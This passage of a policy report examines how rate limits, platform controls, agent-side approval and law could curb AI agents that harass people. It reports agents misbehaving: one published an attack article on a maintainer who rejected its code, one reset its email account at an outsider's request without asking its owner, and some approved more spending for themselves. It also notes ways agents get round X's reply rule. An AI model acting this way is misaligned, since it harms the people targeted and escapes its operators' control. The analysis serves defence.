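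That estimate is optimistic because the two checks may make the same mistakes, for example about a campaigner who uses AI to write many harsh but honest posts about one company. Sharing prompts also exposes private conversations, and the anonymised signals that Schroeder and colleagues propose for their observatory might reveal a pattern without identifying the customer. Sharing adds little against attackers who run open-weight models or switch between providers. The leads that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have passed each other concerned influence operations, so they don't show how well sharing would work against harassment of private people.

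### One article from one account

None of this would have helped Shambaugh much. Coordination detectors compare the wording, timing or links of different accounts, and the attack on him came from one account that published one article on its own blog. The formula from the Telegram study scores pairs of accounts, so it couldn't have been applied. Starting from the target wouldn't have helped either, because he would have had only one link to examine.

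The other kinds of detection would have shown him that the author was a machine, which he already knew. To decide that the article was a reputational attack, somebody had to read it and notice that it invented details and presented a routine decision as prejudice.

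## Field evidence on rate limits and other friction

How well a rate limit works depends on what the service counts. Suppose a service allows 200 messages a day, and an attacker wants to send one person far more.

| The limit applies to each | What the target can receive in a day |
|---|---|
| Account | 200 times the number of accounts the attacker has |
| Internet address | 200 times the number of addresses the attacker can use |
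| Program connected to the service | 200 times the number of programs, or more if the agent uses the ordinary website instead |
| Recipient | 200 |

When an attacker has many accounts, only a cap per recipient limits what the target receives. But the attacker can use up that cap. If the carpenter can receive 200 messages a day from strangers and an agent sends 5,000, a real client's message has about a 4% chance of getting through, assuming the service picks at random. To avoid losing clients' messages, the service would have to put the excess in a separate folder, and somebody would have to search it.

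Per-account caps can still make a campaign more expensive by lowering k, the number of messages each account delivers in the cost model. If accounts cost $1 each, lowering k from 50 to 5 raises the cost of delivering 5,000 messages from $100 to $1,000.

k depends on how long an account survives as well as on its daily cap. An account that can send 50 messages a day and survives for ten days delivers 500. To bring k down to 5, the cap would have to be one message every two days, which ordinary users wouldn't accept. Limiting messages to people who haven't replied is more practical, since friends usually reply. If an account could send a stranger only one message until the stranger answered, 5,000 unanswered messages to one person would take 5,000 accounts.

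### Wikis that made contributing harder

Some of the best evidence on friction comes from wikis, where researchers can see every edit before and after a rule changes. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account for editing. All of them belonged to Wikia, which hosts volunteer-written sites about subjects such as video games and television series. Hill and Shaw compared edits immediately before and after the change, when little else was likely to differ, and used later removal of an edit as a sign of low quality.

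The proportion of low-quality edits fell sharply, but most of the edits the rule deterred were good. Even people who already had accounts contributed less, apparently because edits by outsiders had prompted some of their work.

Having to register a disposable username was enough to deter all these people, so a small obstacle may also stop an impulsive harasser. But it worked because people find registration tedious, and tedium doesn't slow down an agent. As agents get better at opening accounts, a registration requirement will stop fewer of them while still deterring just as many well-meaning people.

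English Wikipedia tried a stronger obstacle. *ACTRIAL wrap-up* (Kudpung, 2018) describes a six-month trial, starting in September 2017, in which new accounts could not create articles directly until they reached a minimum age and number of edits. According to the *Post trial Research Report*, newcomers wrote drafts instead. The volunteers who check new articles substantially reduced their backlog, while those who review drafts struggled to keep up. Wikipedia's editors then voted to make the rule permanent, with 88.8% in favour (The Signpost, 2018).

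Waiting periods probably work better against attacks made in anger than against planned ones. Someone who is furious tonight may have calmed down by the time the account is old enough, but an agent can easily make a few harmless edits and wait.

Some Wikipedias also hold certain edits until a reviewer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) used data from 17 language editions and found little evidence that this greatly affected the quality of contributions. The practice may have discouraged people without accounts, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Review before publication takes a lot of reviewers, but it is one of the few kinds of friction that could stop a single false accusation, because someone checks the accusation before readers see it.

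### X's limits on posts and automated replies

In 2026, X limited free accounts to 50 posts and 200 replies a day. Hypebeast's *X Just Capped Free Accounts at 50 Daily Posts and 200 Replies* reports that the previous allowance was 2,400 posts a day, and that a subscription costing as little as $3 a month lifts the new cap.

Sending 5,000 replies on X in one day used to take three accounts and now takes 25. At about 10 cents per phone verification, the cost rises from 30 cents to $2.50. Someone writing by hand at two minutes a reply would need almost seven hours to reach the daily cap of 200 replies per account, so few human harassers will notice it. X also allows 500 direct messages a day. It presents its limits as a way to reduce strain on its systems, not as protection against abuse.

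A change on February 23 was more relevant to agents. Programs that use X's standard programming interface can now reply to a post only if its author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of that account's posts. Enterprise customers are exempt, according to *変更履歴*, the Japanese edition of X's developer changelog. Since April 20, each post through the interface has cost 1.5 cents, or 20 cents if it contains a link. Sending 5,000 posts would therefore cost $75, or $1,000 with links, while writing them with a small model would cost $1.50.

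The reply rule is well suited to preventing harassment, because the target controls who can reply automatically and extra accounts don't help the attacker. But PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't cover manual replies, so an agent that types into the website can avoid the rule unless X detects the automation. X's developer rules prohibit browser automation, but the ban is unlikely to deter someone already breaking its harassment rules.

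In July, five months after the change, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes Nikita Bier, X's head of product, as saying that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months as X blocked each one. The rule evidently hadn't stopped automated replies. It may have reduced them, but we can't tell from the number of removed accounts without a comparable figure from before February.

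Bier thinks money motivates almost all spam on X. A harasser who earns nothing might give up long before the fortieth attempt, although James Florence kept going for 16 years.

These measures also affected legitimate users. One person told Bier that X had flagged his account as spam and reinstated it about 12 hours after he asked for a review. Ordinal, a posting service, says in *Why can't I choose my X account to leave a comment from* that its customers can no longer use it to comment on most other people's posts.

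### Email rules for bulk senders

Gmail's best-known limits apply to anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Since February 2024, these bulk senders have had to authenticate their email, which means proving that it comes from the domain in its sender address. EmailCloud's *Gmail and Yahoo Require Authentication for Bulk Senders* lists further requirements, including a one-click unsubscribe option and a spam complaint rate below 0.3%.

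Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, and Google made the rule whose effect it is reporting. The figure also doesn't show how much unwanted email disappeared, because spammers who set up authentication are no longer counted even if they send as much spam as before.

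The rules would barely affect a pressure campaign. An attacker could send all 5,000 messages in the cost model in one day without exceeding the threshold, and one with 100 accounts would need to send only 50 from each. An ordinary Gmail account also passes authentication without any work by its owner, and the AI Village agent that emailed Rob Pike used one.

The complaint rate would be more useful if it applied to small senders. A harasser who writes to only one person could have a complaint rate close to 100%, but so could a tenant whose landlord reports every email about a broken boiler.

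These rules also place some burden on legitimate senders. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery company, 36.9% of senders were unfamiliar with the new requirements. Many were too small for the bulk rules to apply, but a local campaign group with a long mailing list could send more than 5,000 messages a day and have no one who knows how to set up authentication.

### Who may submit code

Since February 2026, GitHub has let people who run software projects turn off pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, or accept them only from approved collaborators. Since June, they have also been able to cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit, drafts don't count, and projects can exempt people they trust.

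Maintainers quoted by GitHub like the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says it has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Even OpenClaw's maintainers, whose software runs many of these agents, had to build their own bots to fight spam. GitHub chose these testimonials for its own blog and gives no count of unwanted requests before and after the change.

GitHub concedes that the cap doesn't stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of projects. It also wouldn't have stopped MJ Rathbun, which opened only one pull request to matplotlib before it wrote about Scott Shambaugh. *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user* (Choinière, 2026) describes setting the cap at 20 for the mapping software GRASS, to avoid bothering existing collaborators. That limit is sensible for preventing a flood of pull requests, but an agent can start a dispute with far fewer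 than 20.

Accepting requests only from collaborators would have kept MJ Rathbun out, but it would also have excluded human newcomers. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes one developer who called the February setting "anti-OSS" (against open-source software) because it would shut out new members. GitHub plans to let projects exempt people automatically, based on signs such as account age or previously accepted work. This would help established contributors more than someone submitting a first fix.

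Automatic limits, unlike matplotlib's rule that a human must understand each contribution, leave an agent no individual reviewer to blame for a rejection. Shambaugh and the Wikipedia editors who dealt with TomWikiAssist became targets because they had enforced the rules themselves. An agent rejected by software could still look up who runs the project.

### Tools for the target

Targets can also reduce how much harassment reaches them. X users can let only people they follow or mention reply to their posts. X's *Changelog* describes this setting as early as December 2020. GitHub's *Introducing temporary interaction limits* describes a 24-hour restriction on who can comment, open issues or submit code. These restrictions work against any number of new accounts because they admit only people who are already known to the target or have contributed before.

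A temporary limit is useful against a crowd that will lose interest by the next day, but an agent that runs every thirty minutes can resume as soon as the limit expires. If the carpenter leaves the restriction on permanently, it also blocks new customers. Reply limits don't stop anyone from posting about the target elsewhere.

Ofcom's *Tech firms must up their game to tackle online harms* (2025) recommends that platforms let users block or mute several accounts at once, file multiple reports together and track their progress. At a minute per account, blocking 100 sockpuppets one by one takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the attacker can replace them all for about $26. Batch blocking might cut the target's time to a few minutes, but they would still have to identify the accounts. If the attacker uses a new account for every message, blocking prevents almost none of the messages.

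Filters and delegated moderation reduce how much the target has to read, but someone still has to check the threats. If a friend takes over the inbox, the friend spends the 14 hours needed to check 5,000 messages.

Ofcom also recommends rate limits to prevent mass posting during pile-ons. The Independent describes these as limits on how much a person can post from one account, so they would do little against an attacker with a hundred accounts. The guidance isn't enforceable, and Ofcom plans to report on companies' progress in summer 2027.

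### Limits inside the agent's software

The simplest limit an operator can set is to require approval before the agent publishes anything or writes to a stranger. This might well have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the operator really didn't want it to happen, but that operator had got into the habit of telling the agent to respond without asking.

Approval also has to come from the right person. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, an outsider asked the agent Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its entire email account and twice asked the outsider to confirm. The outsider did so both times, and Ash reset the account without asking its owner. Software outside the model should therefore enforce the approval step and check who gives permission.

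Ramp Labs found a similar weakness in spending limits. Its coding agents ignored budgets they could see, so the researchers made them choose, once they reached the limit, whether to approve more spending or stop. When approval was the default, the agents chose it 97% of the time. A spending cap is much more reliable if the agent has no role in deciding whether to raise it.

Even a strict spending cap does little to limit harassment, because text costs so little to generate. Willison (2026), in *datasette-llm-limits 0.1a0*, gives an example configuration for his data software that caps each user at $1 per rolling 24 hours. That would buy more than 3,000 messages a day from the small language model in the cost model. Generating the $6.30 article would take about a week under the same cap, or less with a cheaper model.

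A cap on the number of messages an agent can send to each person would be more useful. A limit of one unanswered message per recipient would have limited the agent in the February experiment that kept answering the same emails. AI Village's rule against emailing anyone who hadn't written first is stricter. Like X's similar rule on automated replies, it would block some welcome messages.

Operators who run their own scaffold can remove all of these limits. The limits mainly protect people from careless operators, who have no reason to remove them and might leave them on if they were the default.

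### Single articles and false complaints

Message caps can't prevent an attack that consists of one article. The agent MJ Rathbun published its article on its own blog, where no one else reviewed it first. GitHub could have kept the link off matplotlib's pages, and search engines could have ranked the article lower, but both would have had to judge the article's content.

Complaints are difficult to limit for the opposite reason, because many real victims need to file a lot of them. Suppose a platform allows each user ten complaints a day. A woman who receives abuse from 100 accounts would need ten days to report them all, while an attacker with 1,000 sockpuppet accounts could file 10,000 false complaints about her on the first day.

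Capping complaints about each person would stop that flood, but it would also protect someone like Florence, because the platform might ignore the rest of his victims once a few had complained. Batch reporting avoids part of this problem by letting a victim report 100 abusive accounts in one complaint. Platforms could also treat repeated complaints about the same post as one case to examine, instead of as votes for removing it. Repeating a complaint would then give it no more weight, though a moderator would still have to decide whether it was true.

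## Law, court records and the identification of operators

If a platform leaves an attack online, the target can still go to the police or to court. Either route requires someone to hold responsible, and an AI agent has neither legal personhood nor money. The remaining candidates are the operator, the model provider, the scaffold developer and the platform. The operator is the easiest of these to hold legally responsible, but usually the hardest to find.

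### What a target or a prosecutor has to prove

A defamation claim in the United States requires a false statement of fact about the target, publication to at least one other person, fault and harm. The details vary by state. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware Superior Court opinion, Adams (2026) notes that a plaintiff in Tennessee does not have to show financial loss, because humiliation or emotional distress is enough.

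Defamation requires a false statement of fact, which excludes much of what agents might write. The carpenter's reviews were true, so a hundred copies of them aren't defamatory. The matplotlib agent's remark about Scott Shambaugh's "little fiefdom" is probably opinion, which nobody can prove false. Shambaugh would have a better claim over the details the agent invented, if they damaged his reputation.

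The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the target is. A private person generally has to show only negligence, meaning the publisher took less care than a reasonable person would have. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Recklessness here requires real doubts about the truth. Shambaugh could probably sue as a private person. The Supreme Court held in Hutchinson v. Proxmire (1979) that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure by attacking them and then use that status as a defence.

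Under the federal cyberstalking law, 18 U.S.C. 2261A, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. The defendant must also have used the mail, the internet or something similar for a course of conduct, which takes at least two acts. The conduct must have put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or have caused or been likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

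True statements can be part of cyberstalking, though the First Amendment limits prosecutions based on them. In United States v. Yung (2022), a federal appeals court read "harass" narrowly, to mean something close to threatening or intimidating. The case began when a rejected law school applicant attacked his interviewer online. Under the court's reading, posting a hundred reviews that are tedious but true might not be a crime.

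### Three operators

The table applies these rules to an operator who ordered an attack, one who configured an agent carelessly, and one whose agent was manipulated by an outsider. No court has decided a case quite like any of these three, so the entries are predictions.

| Operator | Defamation of a private person | Defamation of a public figure | Federal cyberstalking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the attack | Liable if the agent published damaging falsehoods | Liable if the operator knew or suspected they were false | Guilty if there were at least two acts and serious distress |
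| Configured the agent carelessly | Liable if a reasonable operator would have prevented it | Probably not liable | Not guilty, for lack of intent |
| Had an agent that an outsider manipulated | Liable only if the agent was negligently exposed | Probably not liable | Not guilty, though the outsider may be |

When an operator orders an attack, using an agent to carry it out hardly changes the legal analysis. James Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking, and his use of chatbots for some of the work made no difference to his guilt. An agent may even make intent easier to prove, because its instructions and memory files record what the operator wanted. But one article is only one act, so an operator who orders a single attack may face only a civil claim.

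The careless operator is harder for the law to deal with. If MJ Rathbun's operator is telling the truth, they told an agent to fix bugs and "respond", and it wrote an attack they hadn't read. A combative personality file is weak evidence of intent to harass Shambaugh, whom the operator may never have heard of. If the agent had kept attacking him after the operator found out, leaving it running would have looked increasingly like intent.

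In 1988 Robert Morris released a worm that spread much further than he expected and disabled many of the computers then on the internet. The courts upheld his hacking conviction because he had intended to enter other people's computers, even if he hadn't intended the damage. The same reasoning would not convict a careless operator of cyberstalking, which requires intent to harm or harass a person.

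Threats may be a partial exception. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), a case about a stalker's messages, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows punishment for threats if the sender recklessly ignored how threatening they would seem. A state could therefore prosecute an operator who knew that an agent was sending alarming messages and let it continue. An operator who never looked at the messages would probably still escape liability.

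In a civil case, a private target can argue that a reasonable operator would have required approval before the agent published anything about a named person. A public figure, who must prove malice, has a much weaker case, because an operator who never read the article had no doubts about whether it was true. Ignoring an agent can therefore be legally safer than supervising it badly. Courts do treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of malice, but an operator who writes "you respond, dont ask me" could plausibly attribute the instruction to laziness.

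Some targets of a careless operator may have no legal claim. Suppose an agent sends a carpenter 400 rude emails that contain no false statements of fact and no threats. Defamation law doesn't apply, the operator did not intend to harass anyone, and US courts rarely award damages for emotional distress caused by negligence alone. Depending on the state, the carpenter might get a court order to stop the emails.

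In the third case, the outsider who deceives the agent supplies both the accusation and the intent. In the February experiment, the agent Ash emailed a false accusation without its owner's knowledge. The owner would be negligent only if they should have expected strangers to give the agent orders and should have prevented it. Negligence becomes easier to argue as warnings become common. In *Agents Provocateurs*, a law firm's podcast, Forrest and Caravello used the experiment to advise businesses that they need "really careful and thoughtful monitoring" of their agents.

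### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the law's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that vary in their level of autonomy. This is broad enough to include agents, so a careless operator could not use that defense.

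The law creates no new liability, though, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't blame the agent, but could argue that nobody would have expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer. If an outsider had manipulated an agent, its operator could blame the outsider.

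A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* analysis, state law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, including in managing their property. AB 316 mainly prevents defendants from avoiding that rule by arguing that the agent acted independently. It does not change the First Amendment's actual malice requirement.

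### A tool, not a person

In the most important 2026 ruling on agents, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order on August 4 that had kept a shopping agent off Amazon's site. Amazon had sued Perplexity, the AI company behind the agent, because the agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts and bought things for them. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On this reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

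If courts apply the same reasoning to harassment, the operator would be responsible for what the agent sends. But the judges limited the ruling to hacking law and declined to decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers defamation and negligence.

The result also depended on how the agent worked. It sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sent back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a more autonomous agent, or one that runs on the company's own servers, could lead to a different result. Consumer agents with their own cloud computers, such as OpenAI's Dots, look more like the server-based kind.

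Calling the agent a tool doesn't establish that its operator intended the harm. News emerged in July that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Techdirt describes a general consensus that the companies probably hadn't violated the federal hacking law, partly because no human had decided to break in. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that month that there were no cases on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by agents. The lack of a human decision would give MJ Rathbun's operator much the same defence to a cyberstalking charge.

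Claims Journal (2026) reports that Delaware officials have proposed a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to companies run by AI. A target could then sue a registered company instead of an anonymous person, but an operator could avoid paying damages by using a company with no assets.

### Claims against AI providers

In the first well-known American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) gives two main grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the document he was asking about. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, partly because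 he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher of AI output would have done.

The first ground would rarely protect anyone whose agent publishes an article, because a stranger who reads it on a blog does not see the warnings shown to the user in the chat window. The second ground is more worrying for targets, because they would have to show what a careful operator does, and hardly any accepted practice exists.

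Robby Starbuck, an American activist, has got further with a similar claim against Google. He lists 22 false statements by its AI between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape. Adams refused to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026. The victory is limited, because at this stage a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks only whether he could possibly win. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck also alleges that the AI's output included an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, but that admission could easily be made up too.

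Starbuck says he sent written notices to Google's legal department before any of the 22 statements appeared. If those notices identified the same falsehoods and the responsible people ignored them, that could show actual malice. Notice would help a target more against an agent that keeps repeating an accusation for weeks than against one that publishes a single article, because the target can complain only after the article is out.

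Private businesses may have better cases because they don't have to prove malice. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes Wolf River Electric, whose customers cancelled contracts after seeing false claims in Google search results that the state had sued it. The company noticed the damage only because former customers explained why they had left.

The lawsuit whose allegations most resemble a pressure campaign is Doe v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in April 2026. *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (Moghaddas, 2026) alleges that the plaintiff's former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, then sent them himself to her family, friends and colleagues. ChatGPT was therefore used as a chatbot, not as an agent.

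According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system had closed the man's account in August 2025 for weapons-related activity, and an employee restored it the next day. The woman reported the harassment that November. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no action. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, the day before she sued. On April 13 a judge ordered the company to keep it closed until a May 6 hearing and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

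That order shows what a court can do quickly when the target knows who the attacker is and which provider he uses. Winning damages will be harder. *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, casts doubt on most of the claims because the harm was emotional and the First Amendment restricts negligence claims over speech. It describes negligent defamation as more promising, since OpenAI could have foreseen that the man would forward the reports, but the complaint didn't include that claim.

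Providers can also argue that they didn't know what a user was planning. OpenAI does so in a case about a mass shooting in Florida, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is reasonable when one customer among millions asks for a harsh article, but much weaker after the target has sent the provider that customer's name.

Criminal charges against a provider are unlikely in any of these cases. Just Security explains that people who help with a crime are guilty only if they deliberately take part, and negligence isn't enough.

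### Platforms and scaffold developers

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents US courts from treating a website as the publisher of content that someone else provides. A site that hosts an agent's article is therefore usually not liable for defamation, even after the target complains. This protection has exceptions, including for federal crimes. Under the Take It Down Act of 2025, platforms must remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

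It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a company whose own AI writes the text. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't, because the company helps create the content. Baughman makes a similar argument in *Defamation by chatbot*, though she is also Starbuck's lawyer. In its motion in the Starbuck case, Google challenged his evidence on publication, malice and damages, and Adams didn't rule on Section 230.

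In Bouck, a case about AI-generated advertising, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that the decision isn't binding and came before any findings of fact. Another test may come from xAI, which is both an AI provider and closely tied to the platform X. ABA Journal describes a class action alleging that xAI's chatbot Grok posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days, many of them sexualised.

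An operator might also claim protection under Section 230, which covers users as well as websites, by arguing that the agent provided the article. This seems unlikely to work, because the law defines a content provider as a "person or entity", and if the agent is only a tool, the operator is the person closest to the article's creation.

Scaffold developers are further from the harm. OpenClaw's developers didn't write the article about Shambaugh or host it, and millions of people could use the same software without attacking anyone. The best argument against them is that the software's design encouraged a change that may have made MJ Rathbun more combative. The Shamblog reports that OpenClaw's default personality file includes an instruction for the agent to modify it. To hold the developers liable, a court would still have to decide that a safer default was reasonable, that its absence caused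 the attack, and that developers of free software have a duty to strangers.

### Different rules in Europe and Britain

A German court has taken a stricter view of AI output than the Georgia court did. Techdirt reports that the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content rather than a list of other people's pages.

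Platforms in the European Union lose their protection from liability if they know about illegal content and don't act quickly, so a target's complaint has more legal force there than in the United States. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently file clearly unfounded ones. This is one of the few rules aimed directly at false reporting, but it applies to each complainant separately, and an attacker may have hundreds of accounts.

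The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, but it does little to compensate anyone. HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026) suggests that when no human chose the words, responsibility should attach to creating or running the system rather than to the statement. That would help targets of careless operators, but HIIG concedes that several parties may be responsible for a customised agent.

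A revised EU product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm without proof of fault, but doesn't cover damage to reputation alone. It exempts open-source software developed outside a commercial activity, which could include some agent scaffolds.

The law in England and Wales is harder on careless operators. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, someone commits an offence if they pursue a course of conduct that they know "or ought to know" amounts to harassment, even if they didn't intend to harass anyone. The test is what a reasonable person with the same information would have thought, so an operator who had seen angry replies would have a weaker defence than one who had seen nothing. A prosecutor would also have to persuade the court that the agent's messages were the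 operator's conduct.

Defamation claimants in England generally don't have to prove that the author was at fault, but they must show serious harm to their reputation. The Online Safety Act 2023 gives platforms duties to reduce illegal harassment. Ofcom enforces these duties, which don't give individual targets a right to damages.

### Finding the operator

All of this assumes the target can name a defendant. In the United States, someone attacked by an anonymous account can sue "John Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena to the platform, which may hold an email address and a record of internet connections. A second subpoena, to the email or internet company, may then produce a name if the company kept the records and the operator didn't hide the connection. The process can take months and cost thousands of dollars, compared with $6.30 for the article.

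Florence's case shows how an attacker can break that chain. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts says he used VPNs and foreign email services that don't comply with US legal process or keep identifying records. Investigators still found him, but by then he had been harassing women for 16 years. A civil plaintiff would also lack the investigators' power to search a house.

Evidence is harder to assemble when an operator uses several AI providers. HaystackID, a company that handles legal evidence, notes that records of an agent's conduct can be split between the user's device, the user's account and the AI provider's systems. But switching providers may make the operator easier to identify, since each extra company could hold a payment record and the target needs only one such record. The target would still have difficulty knowing which company to ask, because the article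 doesn't indicate which model wrote it.

When someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer, no provider has records of its use, so only the accounts and internet connection can identify the operator. If those lead abroad, a US judgment may have no practical effect even if it names the operator.

Targets can also investigate on their own. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of MJ Rathbun's operator but didn't publish them because he wanted to avoid a witch hunt. He seems right to have held back. Cheap deanonymisation works on attackers too, but it sometimes picks out the wrong person, whom a crowd could then target.

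### Agent identifiers and verified delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, linked to information such as who is responsible for it and whether it has caused earlier incidents. A website could check the identifier before accepting a post. If the agent attacked someone, the target could report it by its identifier, and investigators could start from the linked information.

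An identifier doesn't by itself prove that a person authorised the agent. Tobin South and colleagues address this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which builds on the system behind "sign in with Google" buttons. Their design uses three digital credentials:

1. A user credential, from a service that has checked who the person is.
2. An agent credential, which describes the agent.
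3. A delegation credential, which ties the two together and states what the agent may do, for example submit code but not publish articles.

The website checks the digital signatures and refuses any action the user has not permitted. The user can cancel the delegation later. With such a system, GitHub could have known that a verified person operated MJ Rathbun without publishing that person's name, and Shambaugh could have asked a court for it.

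As of 2026, only parts of this exist. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025 so that sites can confirm where they come from, and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force have been working on a common standard. A target can use such a signature to learn which provider to subpoena, but it doesn't identify the customer. Signing is voluntary. Perplexity's agent avoided Amazon's block by not sending a label that identified it. Techdirt notes that ordinary browsers and privacy tools also don't send identifying labels.

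An attacker can leave the identifier off and let the agent pose as a human. Websites would then have to treat unidentified visitors with more suspicion and check people as well as agents. Identifiers are therefore likely to work best on careless operators, who would have no reason to remove them if the scaffold added them by default. They also don't help readers of an article on the agent's own blog, unless the hosting company requires a credential too.

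### Anonymous speech and identity in escrow

Dissidents, whistleblowers and people hiding from a violent former partner have good reasons to stay anonymous. They may want an agent to post for them, partly because a model can disguise their writing style. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". A rule requiring agents to reveal their operators could expose such people to those who want to harass them.

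South Korea tried a similar rule for humans in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the rule down, finding no clear reduction in illegal posts. Determined users could avoid verification by moving to foreign sites.

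Supporters of identifiers can reply that the name doesn't have to be public. A separate organisation could hold it in escrow and disclose it if a court ordered it, while the platform would see only proof that a verified person was responsible. Delaware's Supreme Court set a demanding test for such orders in Doe v. Cahill (2005), where a politician sought to identify an online critic. The plaintiff must try to notify the anonymous person. The plaintiff must also produce enough evidence to support the parts of the claim within the plaintiff's control, so merely disliking a harsh review shouldn't be enough to get the reviewer's name.

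Escrow is clearly better than public names, and a rule limited to agents would leave people free to post anonymously by hand. But the escrow organisation would hold a list that hackers and governments would want. Splitting each record between two organisations would protect against a single break-in, but not against a state that can compel both. For someone like Hui Bo, the dissident whom Chinese operators apparently targeted, which country's courts could open the record would matter a great deal.

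Escrow is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. If an attacker pays someone else to register the agent, the target would learn the name of a stranger who may know nothing about the attack.
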